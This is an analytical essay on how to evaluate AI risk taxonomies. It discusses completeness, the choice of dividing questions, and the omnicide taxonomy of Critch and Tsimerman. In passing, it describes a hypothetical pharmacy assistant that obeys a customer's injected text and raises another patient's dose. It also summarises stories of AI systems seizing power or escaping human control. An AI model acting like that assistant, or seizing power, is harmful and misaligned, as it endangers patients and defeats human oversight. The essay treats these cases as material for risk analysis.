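# Judging AI risk taxonomies: completeness, new risks and practical safety measures

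## The claim that many complete taxonomies exist and few are useful

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm, with rules for placing each item in a category. Companies use taxonomies to decide what to test before releasing a product, regulators use them to define what a rule covers, and researchers use them to compare studies. Many have been published. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects the risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks in a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some taxonomies sort harms by cause, others by victim, technology or economic sector. Anyone who builds, chooses or reviews one needs a way to tell a good taxonomy from a bad one.

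Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, proposed a standard. The two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had set out to write an exhaustive taxonomy of AI harms to whole societies, meaning one in which every such harm has a place. They warned that exhaustiveness guarantees nothing about usefulness, and gave an example. Suppose someone sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. A harm on the 7th goes into one category and a harm on the 8th into the other. Every date is either prime or not, so no harm escapes, and nobody learns anything about AI from the result. (A harm that builds up over months has no single date, so even this taxonomy needs a rule, for instance that the day on which the harm began decides.)

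Critch and Russell concluded that a taxonomy is "only useful to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends ...". By this standard, usefulness is a matter of degree, and a taxonomy can be useful by doing either of these things but in no other way. Their abstract makes the weaker claim that many exhaustive taxonomies are possible and some are useful, "particularly" those that reveal unnoticed risks or workable safety measures. "Particularly" allows for other kinds of value, which "only" excludes, and much of the disagreement about taxonomies is over whether those other kinds count. Critch and Russell also write that "some" taxonomies are useful, although the number of possible taxonomies suggests "few".

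### The terms

Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with the development or deployment of AI. For example, the chance that a hospital chatbot recommends a lethal dose is a risk, which is distinct from the harm that occurs if a patient takes that dose and dies.

A taxonomy, or classification, consists of categories and the rules for using them. The category "misuse", for example, needs a rule for what belongs in it, such as that fraud using an AI-generated voice counts because a person intended the deception. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that researchers derive such categories either from concepts or from empirical material.

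A taxonomy is exhaustive if every item within its scope falls into at least one category. Its categories are mutually exclusive if no item falls into more than one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) clearly distinguishes the two properties. It divides omnicides, events in which AI contributes to the killing of all or almost all humans, into unintentional ones and those intended by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. These five categories are exhaustive, but they overlap. If a government and a company deliberately cause an omnicide by releasing a pathogen together, the event fits two of them. Critch and Tsimerman therefore assign each scenario to the earliest category that fits, which in this case is "states". This rule makes the categories exclusive, with the minor drawback that the label omits the company's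 part.

A scope condition states what a taxonomy covers. Critch and Tsimerman's condition is killing, so their taxonomy excludes human extinction through falling birth rates, even if AI caused the fall. A taxonomy is complete only relative to its scope condition, and completeness is easy to achieve when that condition is narrow enough.

Adding a catch-all category makes any list of risks complete. For example, "biased hiring software" and "everything else" form a complete taxonomy of AI risk. The AI Risk Repository's classification by cause lists the entity behind a risk as a human, an AI system or "other". The last category covers both risks that arise between people and systems and risks for which the original document gave no clear cause. About a fifth of the classified risks ended up there.

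### Why "many" is an understatement

There are five ways to sort three harms into categories that cover all of them and do not overlap. Suppose the harms are a hiring tool rejecting qualified women, a fraudster cloning a voice to extract money, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. All three can share one category, each can have its own, or any one can be separated from the other two, which gives three options. Each of the five groupings fits some question that a person could ask about these harms.

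| Sorting | A question that produces it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, fraud and crash together | Did an AI system play a part? |
| Hiring and fraud; crash | Was the injury bodily? |
| Hiring and crash; fraud | Did somebody intend harm? |
| Fraud and crash; hiring | Can the victim tell that something went wrong? |
| Hiring; fraud; crash | What kind of product was it? |

Now add a fourth harm. If it stands alone, the other three can be arranged in 5 ways. If it joins exactly one of them, there are 3 choices of partner and 2 arrangements of the remaining pair, which makes 6. If it joins two, there are 3 choices and a single arrangement of the one left over. If it joins all three, there is 1. The total is 5 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 15. The same reasoning for a fifth harm gives 15 + 20 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 52. In general, writing B(n) for the number of ways to sort n items, with B(0) = 1,

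B(n+1) = Σ C(n,k) · B(k), for k from 0 to n,

where k is the number of old items that stay out of the new item's category and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose them. Mathematicians call the results the Bell numbers. For 10 items the number is 115,975. For 24 items, which is how many subdomains of harm the AI Risk Repository distinguishes, it is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷.

All 115,975 sortings are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so the two properties that authors most often claim for a taxonomy are no reason to prefer one sorting to another.

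Most of the ways to sort ten harms would not help answer any question anyone would ask, so the number of taxonomies worth considering is far smaller than the Bell number. The Bell numbers are also too low in one respect, because they exclude overlapping categories. If categories may share members, three items can be sorted in 109 ways instead of 5. Overlap is common in practice. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) allows it on purpose, so that a worker's illness and damage to public health can both apply to the same event.

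A taxonomy also has to place harms that are not yet on the list, and two people who agree on every known case can still be using different taxonomies. For example, the questions "Did somebody intend harm?" and "Did the system imitate a voice?" sort the three harms above identically. But if a terrorist designs a pathogen with the help of AI, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

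Multiple valid classifications are also common in policy work. In its interim report, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) examined AI risks first by the technology's characteristics, then by inappropriate use and human-machine interaction, and finally by vulnerability. A chatbot that invents medical facts could appear under all three, as a technical limitation, an object of misplaced trust and a danger to patients who cannot afford a doctor.

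### What people want from a taxonomy

Critch grants that an exhaustive taxonomy can be worthless but still defends exhaustive argument as a way to find risks. In an Alignment Forum post that shares the title of the paper *TASRA*, Critch (2023) hoped the paper would make the case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks". He added that people outside LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI risk, often do not assume this approach has value.

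The method comes from fault tree analysis in safety engineering, in which an engineer starts from the failure to avoid and asks a question at each branch. If the possible answers leave no gap, the ends of the branches cover every way the failure could happen, including ways nobody had considered at the start. Critch and Russell apply this method to a 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which they call useful but incomplete. It presumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention, so it had no proper place for harm from several systems whose makers wanted different things. Their own taxonomy does have a place for such harm. It sorts harms by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. This is reasonable evidence that looking for gaps can reveal a whole class of harm. It is weaker evidence that exhaustive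 trees are better than other methods, because Critch and Russell did not compare people who used a tree with people who used another method, such as studying past accidents.

Critch's later work with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has another purpose, which is to answer people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask "But how?". Critch and Tsimerman hope that public stories, arranged to cover all the possibilities, will build enough common knowledge for large institutions to act. They deliberately offer no solutions because, in their view, solutions raise political questions about who should hold the power to prevent an omnicide. Under the strict 2023 wording, the taxonomy can be useful only so far as it reveals new risks, but its stated aim is to make a known danger plausible. The milder wording of the abstract fits this work better.

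Slattery and colleagues want a shared reference because people use the same terms for different risks. "Privacy", they point out, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so two companies that both claim to have dealt with privacy may have done unrelated things. A common set of categories lets a reader compare the claims and see what is missing, and Slattery and colleagues expect it to help companies and governments decide where to put controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes the related argument that well-designed taxonomies help people assess and reduce risks systematically. These views are closer to Critch and Russell's than they look, because a common vocabulary may indirectly help people find new risks and better measures. The dispute is about whether to call the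 vocabulary useful before anyone has shown that it does this.

Practitioners who have to release a product tend to want a shorter taxonomy. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, built a taxonomy for testing its own chatbots. They advise organisations to focus on concrete, present-day harms because they think abstract concerns such as existential risk give little practical guidance today. The agency chose three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice (medical or legal, for example) and political content, which matters because the public expects a civil service to be neutral. Other organisations would choose differently. A maker of aerospace parts may care far more about wrong technical figures than about hateful text, while the operator of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities.

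Goh and colleagues would split a category only where its parts need different mitigations. This is close to the second half of the 2023 standard, although their reasoning starts from a testing team's budget. Their advice has a limit that they partly acknowledge. It suits organisations that deploy chatbots, but it relies on someone having already compiled a longer list, because it tells these organisations to start from broad collections, such as the AI Risk Repository, and cut them down. A list of present harms also goes out of date as systems change, and an organisation can't tell from the list alone when that has happened.

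### The case against taxonomies

Some of the sharpest criticism of taxonomies comes from people who make them. Abercrombie and colleagues built theirs with volunteers from law, journalism, computer science and other fields, and then listed the harms such work can do. They argue that existing taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, and that a small number of categories can oversimplify what happened. Classification can also normalise harm. If police arrest a man because of a faulty face match, his case is filed under "loss of right to liberty and security", a label that conveys little of how the arrest affected him. They also call taxonomies "political projects" and warn that the effort may not reduce harm at all, for example because the categories don't match how developers design systems.

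Abercrombie and colleagues offer these as warnings and do not measure how often the problems occur. Ineffectiveness is still the most serious charge, and Critch and Russell would accept it, since a taxonomy that does not change what anyone does fails half of their test. The charge of bias is relevant because their standard does not specify whom risks must be "new" to or whom interventions must be "helpful" to. A developer and a community near a data centre could therefore apply it to the same taxonomy and reach different verdicts.

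Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that taxonomies help people reach safety solutions but are not solutions in themselves, and that general taxonomies are too broad to put into practice directly. They give the example of education, where a general "privacy" category fits badly. Schools accept more surveillance by legitimate authorities than the rest of society does and share sensitive information about pupils with parents and staff, but they also value a protected space in which pupils can make mistakes. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want each community to rework the categories in its own terms, which they call vernacularisation.

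Slattery and colleagues regard varying meanings of "privacy" as a source of confusion, which is a reason to want a shared reference, but Kennedy and Vargas Campos regard some of the variation as correct. Both can be right if people use a general taxonomy for comparison and a local one for work in a particular school, and someone records how the local categories map onto the general ones.

The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the same advisory body, makes the bluntest objection. It calls a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the remark and reply that a clear taxonomy of harms is worth having anyway. A better reply is that a list goes stale when a new risk appears, whereas a dividing question such as "did somebody intend the harm?" also covers harms that nobody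 has yet imagined. The objection therefore holds against lists of individual risks but doesn't apply to exhaustive categories. However, a category wide enough to hold every unknown harm may give its user very little guidance, which is a milder form of the prime-number problem.

The UN body also kept classifying risks, but preferred to look at them from the perspective of vulnerable communities and the commons. Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* quotes the report's explanation that this moves attention from the "what" of each risk to "who" is at risk and "where", and to who should be accountable.

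### An order for the judgement

These positions conflict less once each taxonomy has a stated purpose, so a reviewer should establish the purpose first. A set of stories for the public and a test plan for a chatbot need different standards. The purpose determines which differences between harms matter, and this guides the choice of the dividing question. The reviewer should then check completeness against the scope condition and look for catch-all categories. Passing this check doesn't show that a taxonomy is useful, since tens of thousands of useless ones would also pass.

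The reviewer then needs evidence from outside the taxonomy. People who did not write it should try to place real risks and incidents in its categories, because users can learn nothing from an empty category if they cannot agree on what belongs there. Next, a discovery test checks whether people who use the taxonomy find valid risks that a stated baseline missed. An intervention test then checks whether knowing a risk's category changes which safety measure to choose. It comes last because nobody can choose a measure against a risk that nobody has noticed. A taxonomy meant for shared vocabulary or public explanation can fail both the discovery and intervention tests and still serve its purpose, unless it is also presented as a tool for finding risks or choosing safeguards.

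## Choosing what to divide the risks by

Logic alone cannot determine which question a taxonomy should use to divide risks. Grouping risks by the number of properties they share does not solve the problem, because it works only if some properties count more than others. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things share the same number of properties. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

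### Why counting shared properties fails

The three cases from the previous section can be sorted only by whether somebody intended harm and whether the harm was bodily. The car crash caused unintended bodily harm, the hiring tool caused unintended harm that wasn't bodily, and the voice-cloning fraud caused intended harm that wasn't bodily. A poisoning would fit the fourth combination, intended bodily harm.

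A predicate is anything one can say of a harm, such as "unintended". With only these two facts, every predicate amounts to a selection from the four descriptions. "Unintended" includes two of them, and "unintended or bodily" includes three. Each description is either in the selection or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. Two harms share a predicate if it includes both of their descriptions. The other two descriptions can each be in or out, so any two harms with different descriptions share 2² = 4 predicates.

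| Shared by the crash and the hiring decision | Shared by the crash and the fraud |
|---|---|
| Unintended | Intended or bodily, but not both |
| Unintended or bodily | Intended or bodily, or both |
| Not both intended and bodily | Not both intended and bodily |
| Any harm at all | Any harm at all |

The crash and the hiring decision agree on intent, while the crash and the fraud agree on neither fact, yet each pair shares four predicates. In general, n complete descriptions give 2ⁿ predicates, and any two different harms share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first harm, and the same number are true of only the second. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that either thing has, which gives

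2ⁿ⁻² / (3 · 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3

for every pair, as long as n is finite.

To exclude contrived predicates such as "intended or bodily, but not both", we need something besides logic to tell us which predicates are contrived. Imagine a language that has the word "mixed" for that predicate and no word for "bodily". Its speakers would have to describe a bodily injury as "intended or mixed, but not both", and "bodily" would look contrived to them. Blumson points out that the list of properties can also be too restricted. If only complete descriptions count as properties, two different things never share any, so every pair is again equally similar. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) made the related complaint that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with "the unpromising task of settling what to count as a property".

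Blumson's solution is to keep the count but weight each property by how natural or important it is. The theorem is therefore compatible with some taxonomies being better than others, but it shows that anyone who prefers one taxonomy to another already has a view about which properties matter. A reviewer can ask them to state that view.

### Categories that support predictions

Some philosophers of science answer that a property matters if it allows people to infer other things. Carl Hempel applied this idea to scientific classification in his 1965 essay "Fundamentals of Taxonomy". He considered a category valuable to science when its defining features go together with many others, so that scientists can make general claims about its members. For example, people can infer a sample's density and melting point from the fact that it is gold, but they can infer very little from the fact that it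 weighs less than a kilogram.

Nelson Goodman showed that these inferences depend on the choice of predicate. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before some future date and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. The emeralds examined so far are therefore also grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Goodman called a predicate projectible if it supports predictions about new cases. He argued that "green" is projectible and "grue" isn't because people have used "green" in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment, and that the form of the words cannot explain the difference. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity,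 and offered a general theorem that covers both.

"Voice-cloning fraud" is probably a projectible category. If calling the supposed relative back on a known number stops several of these frauds, it will probably stop the next one, because the trick depends on the victim not checking. "Harm that began on a prime-numbered day" supports no such prediction. Many real categories fall in between, and entrenchment is a weak guide to them because AI systems are new. "Software defect" has a long record, but engineers built up most of it on programs they could read line by line, so the same remedies may not work on a large neural network.

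Philosophers disagree about whether good categories reflect divisions in nature. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is any such thing as a natural kind. Like Goodman, he says there are only "relevant kinds". The builder of an AI risk taxonomy doesn't have to settle this. People's purposes determine which predictions they want from a category, but they need evidence to tell whether the category supports those predictions. For example, a hospital may want to know which errors a second check would catch, but it would have to study actual errors to find out whether "dosage errors" are alike in that respect.

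### One incident, sorted five ways

In an invented incident, an online pharmacy uses an AI assistant to process repeat prescriptions. A pharmacist used to approve every change of dose, but the managers dropped that step after a rival began promising delivery within an hour. A customer who wants extra painkillers to sell writes a message that the assistant mistakes for an instruction from staff. The assistant raises the dose on the account of another patient with the same name. That patient takes the tablets as the label directs and ends up in hospital.

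| Dividing question | Where the incident goes | Decision that the answer helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what intent? | A customer intended fraud; nobody intended the injury | Whom to deter, restrict or hold responsible |
| In what domain is the harm? | Physical health | Which regulator and which experts to involve |
| What was the technical mechanism? | The assistant obeyed an outsider's text and picked the wrong record | What engineers should repair |
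| At what stage did the problem arise? | The injury came after deployment; the weakness existed before it | When to test, and who should do it |
| Was it accident, misuse or structure? | All three | Whether to improve the system, restrict its users or change incentives |

Sorting risks by actor and intent suits the police and the courts. But the customer's intent explains the fraud and not the injury, so the incident could count as intentional or unintentional depending on which one the taxonomy classifies. Neither label would show that the pharmacist was missing. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, particularly when the only record of an incident is a news report.

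A domain is usually easier to identify, and dividing risks by domain suits governments because ministries and regulators already organize their work that way. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) mostly divides risks this way. It draws on 86 documents, selected from an initial pool of 1,781, and lists 13 categories of large-scale risk, including democracy, the economy, the environment and warfare. But incidents in the same domain can need unrelated remedies. The pharmacy injury and a car crash would both fall under "physical health", although better road detection would not have helped the patient.

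The 13 categories also mix different ways of dividing risks. "Environment" is defined by what is harmed, while "control" is defined by a cause, AI systems acting against human interests. An AI system that escaped human control and polluted a river would belong in both. Uuk and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a first version, and they list 50 sources of risk separately, so a reader can partly recover the distinction.

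Dividing risks by technical mechanism is useful to engineers mainly because the same mechanism can cause failures in many domains. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, trace accidents to the fragility of machine learning, which can fail unpredictably in cars, power plants, hospitals and financial markets. A repair that works in one may work in the others. In the pharmacy, engineers could stop the assistant from treating a customer's text as a command. But if a report recorded only this mechanism, managers would not learn from it that they had removed the person who might have caught the error.

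The stage of development matters most when developers lose the ability to correct mistakes later. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer can't revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, so it relies much more on tests before release. The line between stages is less sharp for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. Dividing risks by stage is also difficult because a risk can originate at one stage and appear at another. A recital in the EU's AI Act likewise states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. If the pharmacy files its incident under "deployment", its staff may overlook the design choice that let customers issue commands.

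### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when somebody is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. People who worry about misuse tend to propose limiting access or reviewing research before publication, while those who worry about accidents tend to propose systems that are easier to interpret and less likely to fail in new conditions.

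Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both approaches concentrate on the last step before the harm. They propose adding a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how existing pressures affect what they do with the technology. Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they may still have made war more likely. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

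Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an example of pressure acting on the technology. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. They report that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. If the crash was purely a technical accident, the remedy is better engineering, but if the pressure mattered too, regulation and legal liability also become relevant.

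Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast the perspectives by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If the risk would have dropped substantially, it makes sense to focus on that person. If it would have stayed about the same, the situation needs to change. This test is helpful, but its result can be unclear. One Uber engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved a life, but the next engineer would still have faced the same pressure. In the pharmacy, keeping the pharmacist's check would probably have prevented this injury, but whether pharmacies in general would keep such checks depends on how many customers they lose to rivals that deliver faster.

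The three terms work better as perspectives than as exclusive categories. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that the category would then have vague boundaries. Negligence similarly blurs the older distinction between accident and misuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between the two. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" can already imply blame when a company deploys a product, and gave Boeing's 737 MAX as an example. The pharmacy's negligence would count as an accident in his usage, but not for a reader who takes the word to mean that nobody was at fault.

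A structural account also directs attention away from individuals, so managers who dropped a safety check could blame the market for their own choice.

### From a purpose to a finished taxonomy

Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann published a method for building taxonomies in 2013. The builder first states a meta-characteristic, a broad property that should follow from the taxonomy's purpose and is the basis for choosing all the other characteristics. The builder then works in rounds. In a conceptual round, they propose divisions from theory and look for items that fit. In an empirical round, they start from items and look for what separates them. The work ends when the taxonomy meets eight objective conditions and five subjective ones.

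To meet the objective conditions, the builder must have examined all the items or a representative sample, and every category must contain at least one item. The last round must not have added, merged or split anything. No dimension, category or combination of categories may repeat another.

The subjective conditions require judgement:

- **Concise:** there are few enough dimensions for a person to keep track of.
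- **Robust:** there are enough dimensions to separate items that differ in important ways.
- **Comprehensive:** the taxonomy is exhaustive.
- **Extendible:** someone can add a dimension or category without rebuilding the rest.
- **Explanatory:** a user learns something about an item from its position.

Conciseness and robustness conflict, because each new dimension separates more items but gives the user more to remember. The explanatory condition is the closest to Hempel's idea of a good category. None of the thirteen conditions requires a taxonomy to reveal a new risk or recommend a safety measure, so a taxonomy can meet them all and still fail the 2023 standard.

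Zhang applied the method to threat actors, the people or groups who might use AI to cause harm. This was meant to help developers design tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse before they release a model. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that they described attackers in very different levels of detail. Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "well-resourced" without defining it, and some described no attacker at all.

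Zhang's meta-characteristic, the set of capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI, led to six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each has four or five tiers, 29 in total, which allow 12,500 profiles. Zhang leaves out motive, which is reasonable in a taxonomy for someone deciding how much time, money and expertise to give the people in a test, though it would be a serious omission in one for criminal investigators.

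The attributes can affect how a developer tests a model. Zhang's examples include a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and a group of five criminals who want quick profits. A policy might call both "moderately capable". For the researcher, who already has the relevant knowledge, Zhang recommends testing the model's help with planning, and for the criminals, its ability to fill gaps in their knowledge.

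Zhang then judged that the taxonomy met all thirteen conditions. The evidence for some of these judgments is thin. For robustness, Zhang cited the taxonomy's own explanations of why each attribute matters. For the condition about examining a representative sample, Zhang relied on a review of the literature on threats and did not sort a sample of actual attackers.

The worked examples also suggest that the tiers are hard to apply. The researcher has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer products but gets the "intermediate" tier for technical sophistication, which Zhang defines as running one's own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure but get the "dedicated" tier, which Zhang reserves for infrastructure the actor owns and controls. These mismatches don't undermine the choice of attributes, but they were missed in the self-assessment. The method lets authors decide when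 their taxonomy is finished, so they usually assess their own work. A reviewer should therefore treat a full set of passes as the authors' account of their design, not as outside evidence.

### Whether other purposes stand alone

Other purposes fit Critch and Russell's strict wording if people value them only because they help find risks or guide action. They are separate purposes if someone would have a good reason to want them even if they didn't help with either.

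Shared terms are useful mainly because they help people compare assessments and act on them. Zhang illustrates what happens without shared terms by citing a study by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and the researchers had to construct a common taxonomy afterwards to compare the ratings at all. Differences in which attributes the agencies assessed accounted for 38% of the divergence, which a common list of attributes would have removed. AI developers have a similar problem if one tests whether a model helps novices and another tests whether it helps experts. Shared terms make the mismatch visible to whoever has to decide whether to release the model.

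Counting incidents is also largely a means to better decisions, but it places different demands on a taxonomy. Suppose a regulator records 30 accidents one year and 45 the next. If it began filing negligence under "accident" in the second year, the increase may come only from that change. A regulator therefore needs categories that stay the same, while a researcher looking for overlooked risks wants to revise them whenever something doesn't fit. Overlapping categories also inflate the total, because the pharmacy incident would be counted under accident, misuse and structure. A regulator can avoid both problems by keeping a fixed set of categories for statistics and letting researchers use another.

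Legal categories guide action unusually directly because a law can attach a duty to a category. The EU's AI Act does this with "systemic risk", which it ties to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and to effects that can spread at scale. Uuk and colleagues note that in finance the term usually refers to the collapse of an entire financial system. A lawyer has to follow the statutory definition even if another one would explain the danger better. Law also has purposes besides prevention. The pharmacy's patient may be entitled to compensation, and a court needs categories to decide who owes it, even if everyone already understands the risk and the pharmacy has since closed.

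Explaining AI risk to the public can also be reason enough to build a taxonomy. Citizens have a reason to understand a technology that affects them, even if they never discover a risk or choose a safeguard. Such a taxonomy succeeds if people understand the subject better after using it, but a familiar label can make their understanding worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *An intervention to shape policy dialogue* warned about calling the dangers of advanced AI "accidents". AI researchers might agree that preventing accidents is important because they are thinking of self-driving cars, while the speaker means something much larger.

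The word "only" in the 2023 standard is therefore too strong for taxonomies in general. It is more defensible for taxonomies presented as tools for reducing risk, if indirect benefits count. But almost any taxonomy could eventually contribute to safety, so a builder who claims an indirect benefit should have to show the intermediate step. For example, if the claimed benefit is comparison, two teams using the taxonomy should be able to compare results that they couldn't compare before.

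## Checking completeness, and what completeness proves

Once a builder has chosen what to divide by, making the taxonomy exhaustive is easy. The simplest way is a chain of yes/no questions. One answer to each question puts the case in a category, and the other leads to the next question.

Suppose a taxonomy's scope condition is "a self-driving car hits a pedestrian", and its builder asks three questions in order, stopping at the first "no". Did the car detect the pedestrian? Did it do so early enough to stop? Did it brake? Every collision then belongs to one of four categories: no detection, late detection, no braking, or a collision despite timely detection and braking, perhaps because of ice. The 2018 Uber crash belongs under "no braking" because the car's emergency brake was disabled.

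A chain of k questions that stops at the first "no" has k + 1 end categories, one for each question where the first "no" can occur and one for cases that get "yes" every time. Every case within the scope therefore fits exactly one category, because it can have only one first "no" or none at all. If the builder asked all the questions about every case instead, there would be up to 2ᵏ combinations of answers. The three questions about collisions would give eight, although some are impossible, since a car that never detects a pedestrian can't detect them in time.

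This proof assumes that each question has a yes or no answer for every case that reaches it. "Did the driver look up in time?" has neither if the car had no driver. A taxonomy's builder can fix this by counting cases where the question doesn't apply as "no". The last category also deserves a close look, because it holds everything the questions didn't sort into an earlier category, including things nobody has thought of.

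### The taxonomy of omnicidal futures

Critch and Russell used the same logic for their accountability taxonomy, and Critch and Tsimerman used it to sort omnicides. The omnicide taxonomy amounts to a chain of four questions leading to five categories, with a story to illustrate each.

| Question | Answer that ends the chain | Category | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an intent to kill lie behind the deaths? | No | Unintentional | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
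| Did a state hold the intent? | Yes | States | Governments program "red lines" into drone fleets, and automatic retaliation grows into a world war. |
| Did another institution hold it? | Yes | Institutions | A robotics company releases a pathogen during armed conflict between such companies and governments. |
| Did individuals hold it? | Yes | Individuals | Groups that want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works. |
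| | No | AI itself | A social media system obtains a more capable AI, and the two take power and later use humans as raw material. |

The order of the questions matters because each case goes into the earliest category that fits. If an AI system that intended to kill persuaded a government to start a war of extermination, the case would count under "states". With the order reversed, it would count under "AI itself". Both versions are exhaustive, but someone using them to count the scenarios that involve an AI system with lethal intentions would get different totals.

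The last step of the chain also needs more than logic. It attributes an intent to an AI system because no state, institution or individual holds it, which follows only if nothing else can hold an intent to kill. Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals concerns a relatively small group. If "individuals" covers only such groups, a violent online movement with a million members and no organisation would fall under "AI itself". The tree would still be exhaustive, but that label would be wrong. Defining "individuals" as any people who act outside an institution fixes the problem.

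What does a complete tree prove, then? Critch and Tsimerman write that preventing all five pathways is logically necessary for human survival. This is true, but it would also be true of an incomplete list, since any single omnicide would be enough to end humanity or nearly so. Completeness adds the converse. If none of the five kinds of omnicide happens, no AI-driven omnicide happens. The same reasoning gives a limit on the total probability. Writing A₁ to A₅ for the categories,

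P(omnicide) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + P(A₄) + P(A₅),

and the two sides are equal if the categories are mutually exclusive. Someone who could show that each probability was at most 1 in 1,000 would know that the total was at most 5 in 1,000. An incomplete list gives no such limit. This is a real benefit of completeness, although the tree doesn't supply any of the five probabilities.

### What a complete tree leaves open

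Completeness doesn't show that the scope is right. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling births because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Their reason is sensible for a paper about urgent dangers, but readers couldn't tell from the tree that the omission mattered, because its questions apply only to cases that already meet the scope condition. Likewise, the taxonomy leaves out gradual disempowerment unless it ends in mass death. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in a paper of that name, as people slowly losing control of politics, the economy or culture.

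Completeness also doesn't show that people can apply the terms. Critch and Tsimerman's most difficult term is "intent". They count an omnicide as intentional even if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. They compare this to transferred intent, a legal doctrine under which a person who commits one intentional murder is also guilty of murder, not manslaughter, for the other deaths it causes. Under this rule, the drone war counts as intentional, though no leader in the story wants humanity to die and many readers would otherwise call it an accident. The leaders program the drones to attack anyone who crosses a line, each attack crosses another line, and backing down would look weak.

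The rule is harder to apply to the other stories. In the "unintentional" one, machines kill violent protesters "as pests", which looks like an intent to kill. The story stays in its category because most people die of hunger, not from these killings. If half had died in the protests and half from hunger, the rule wouldn't give a clear answer. The "AI itself" story includes a world war, which kills a large part of humanity, between humans who accept rule by AI and humans who reject it. Critch and Tsimerman say that this category involves no human intention to commit omnicide. But their rule on transferred intent requires only an intention to kill some people, which soldiers in a war normally have, so a strict reader could move the story to an earlier category. The tree is still exhaustive because each story has a place in it, but two careful people may disagree about which one.

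Another limit is that a taxonomy can be proved complete without anyone knowing which pathways its categories contain. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with one story and write that each kind of omnicide "warrants different preventive measures", but they don't propose any. The "Unintentional" category could contain thousands of pathways that have little in common with their example of robots gaining legal rights.

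### Fault trees and knowledge of the system

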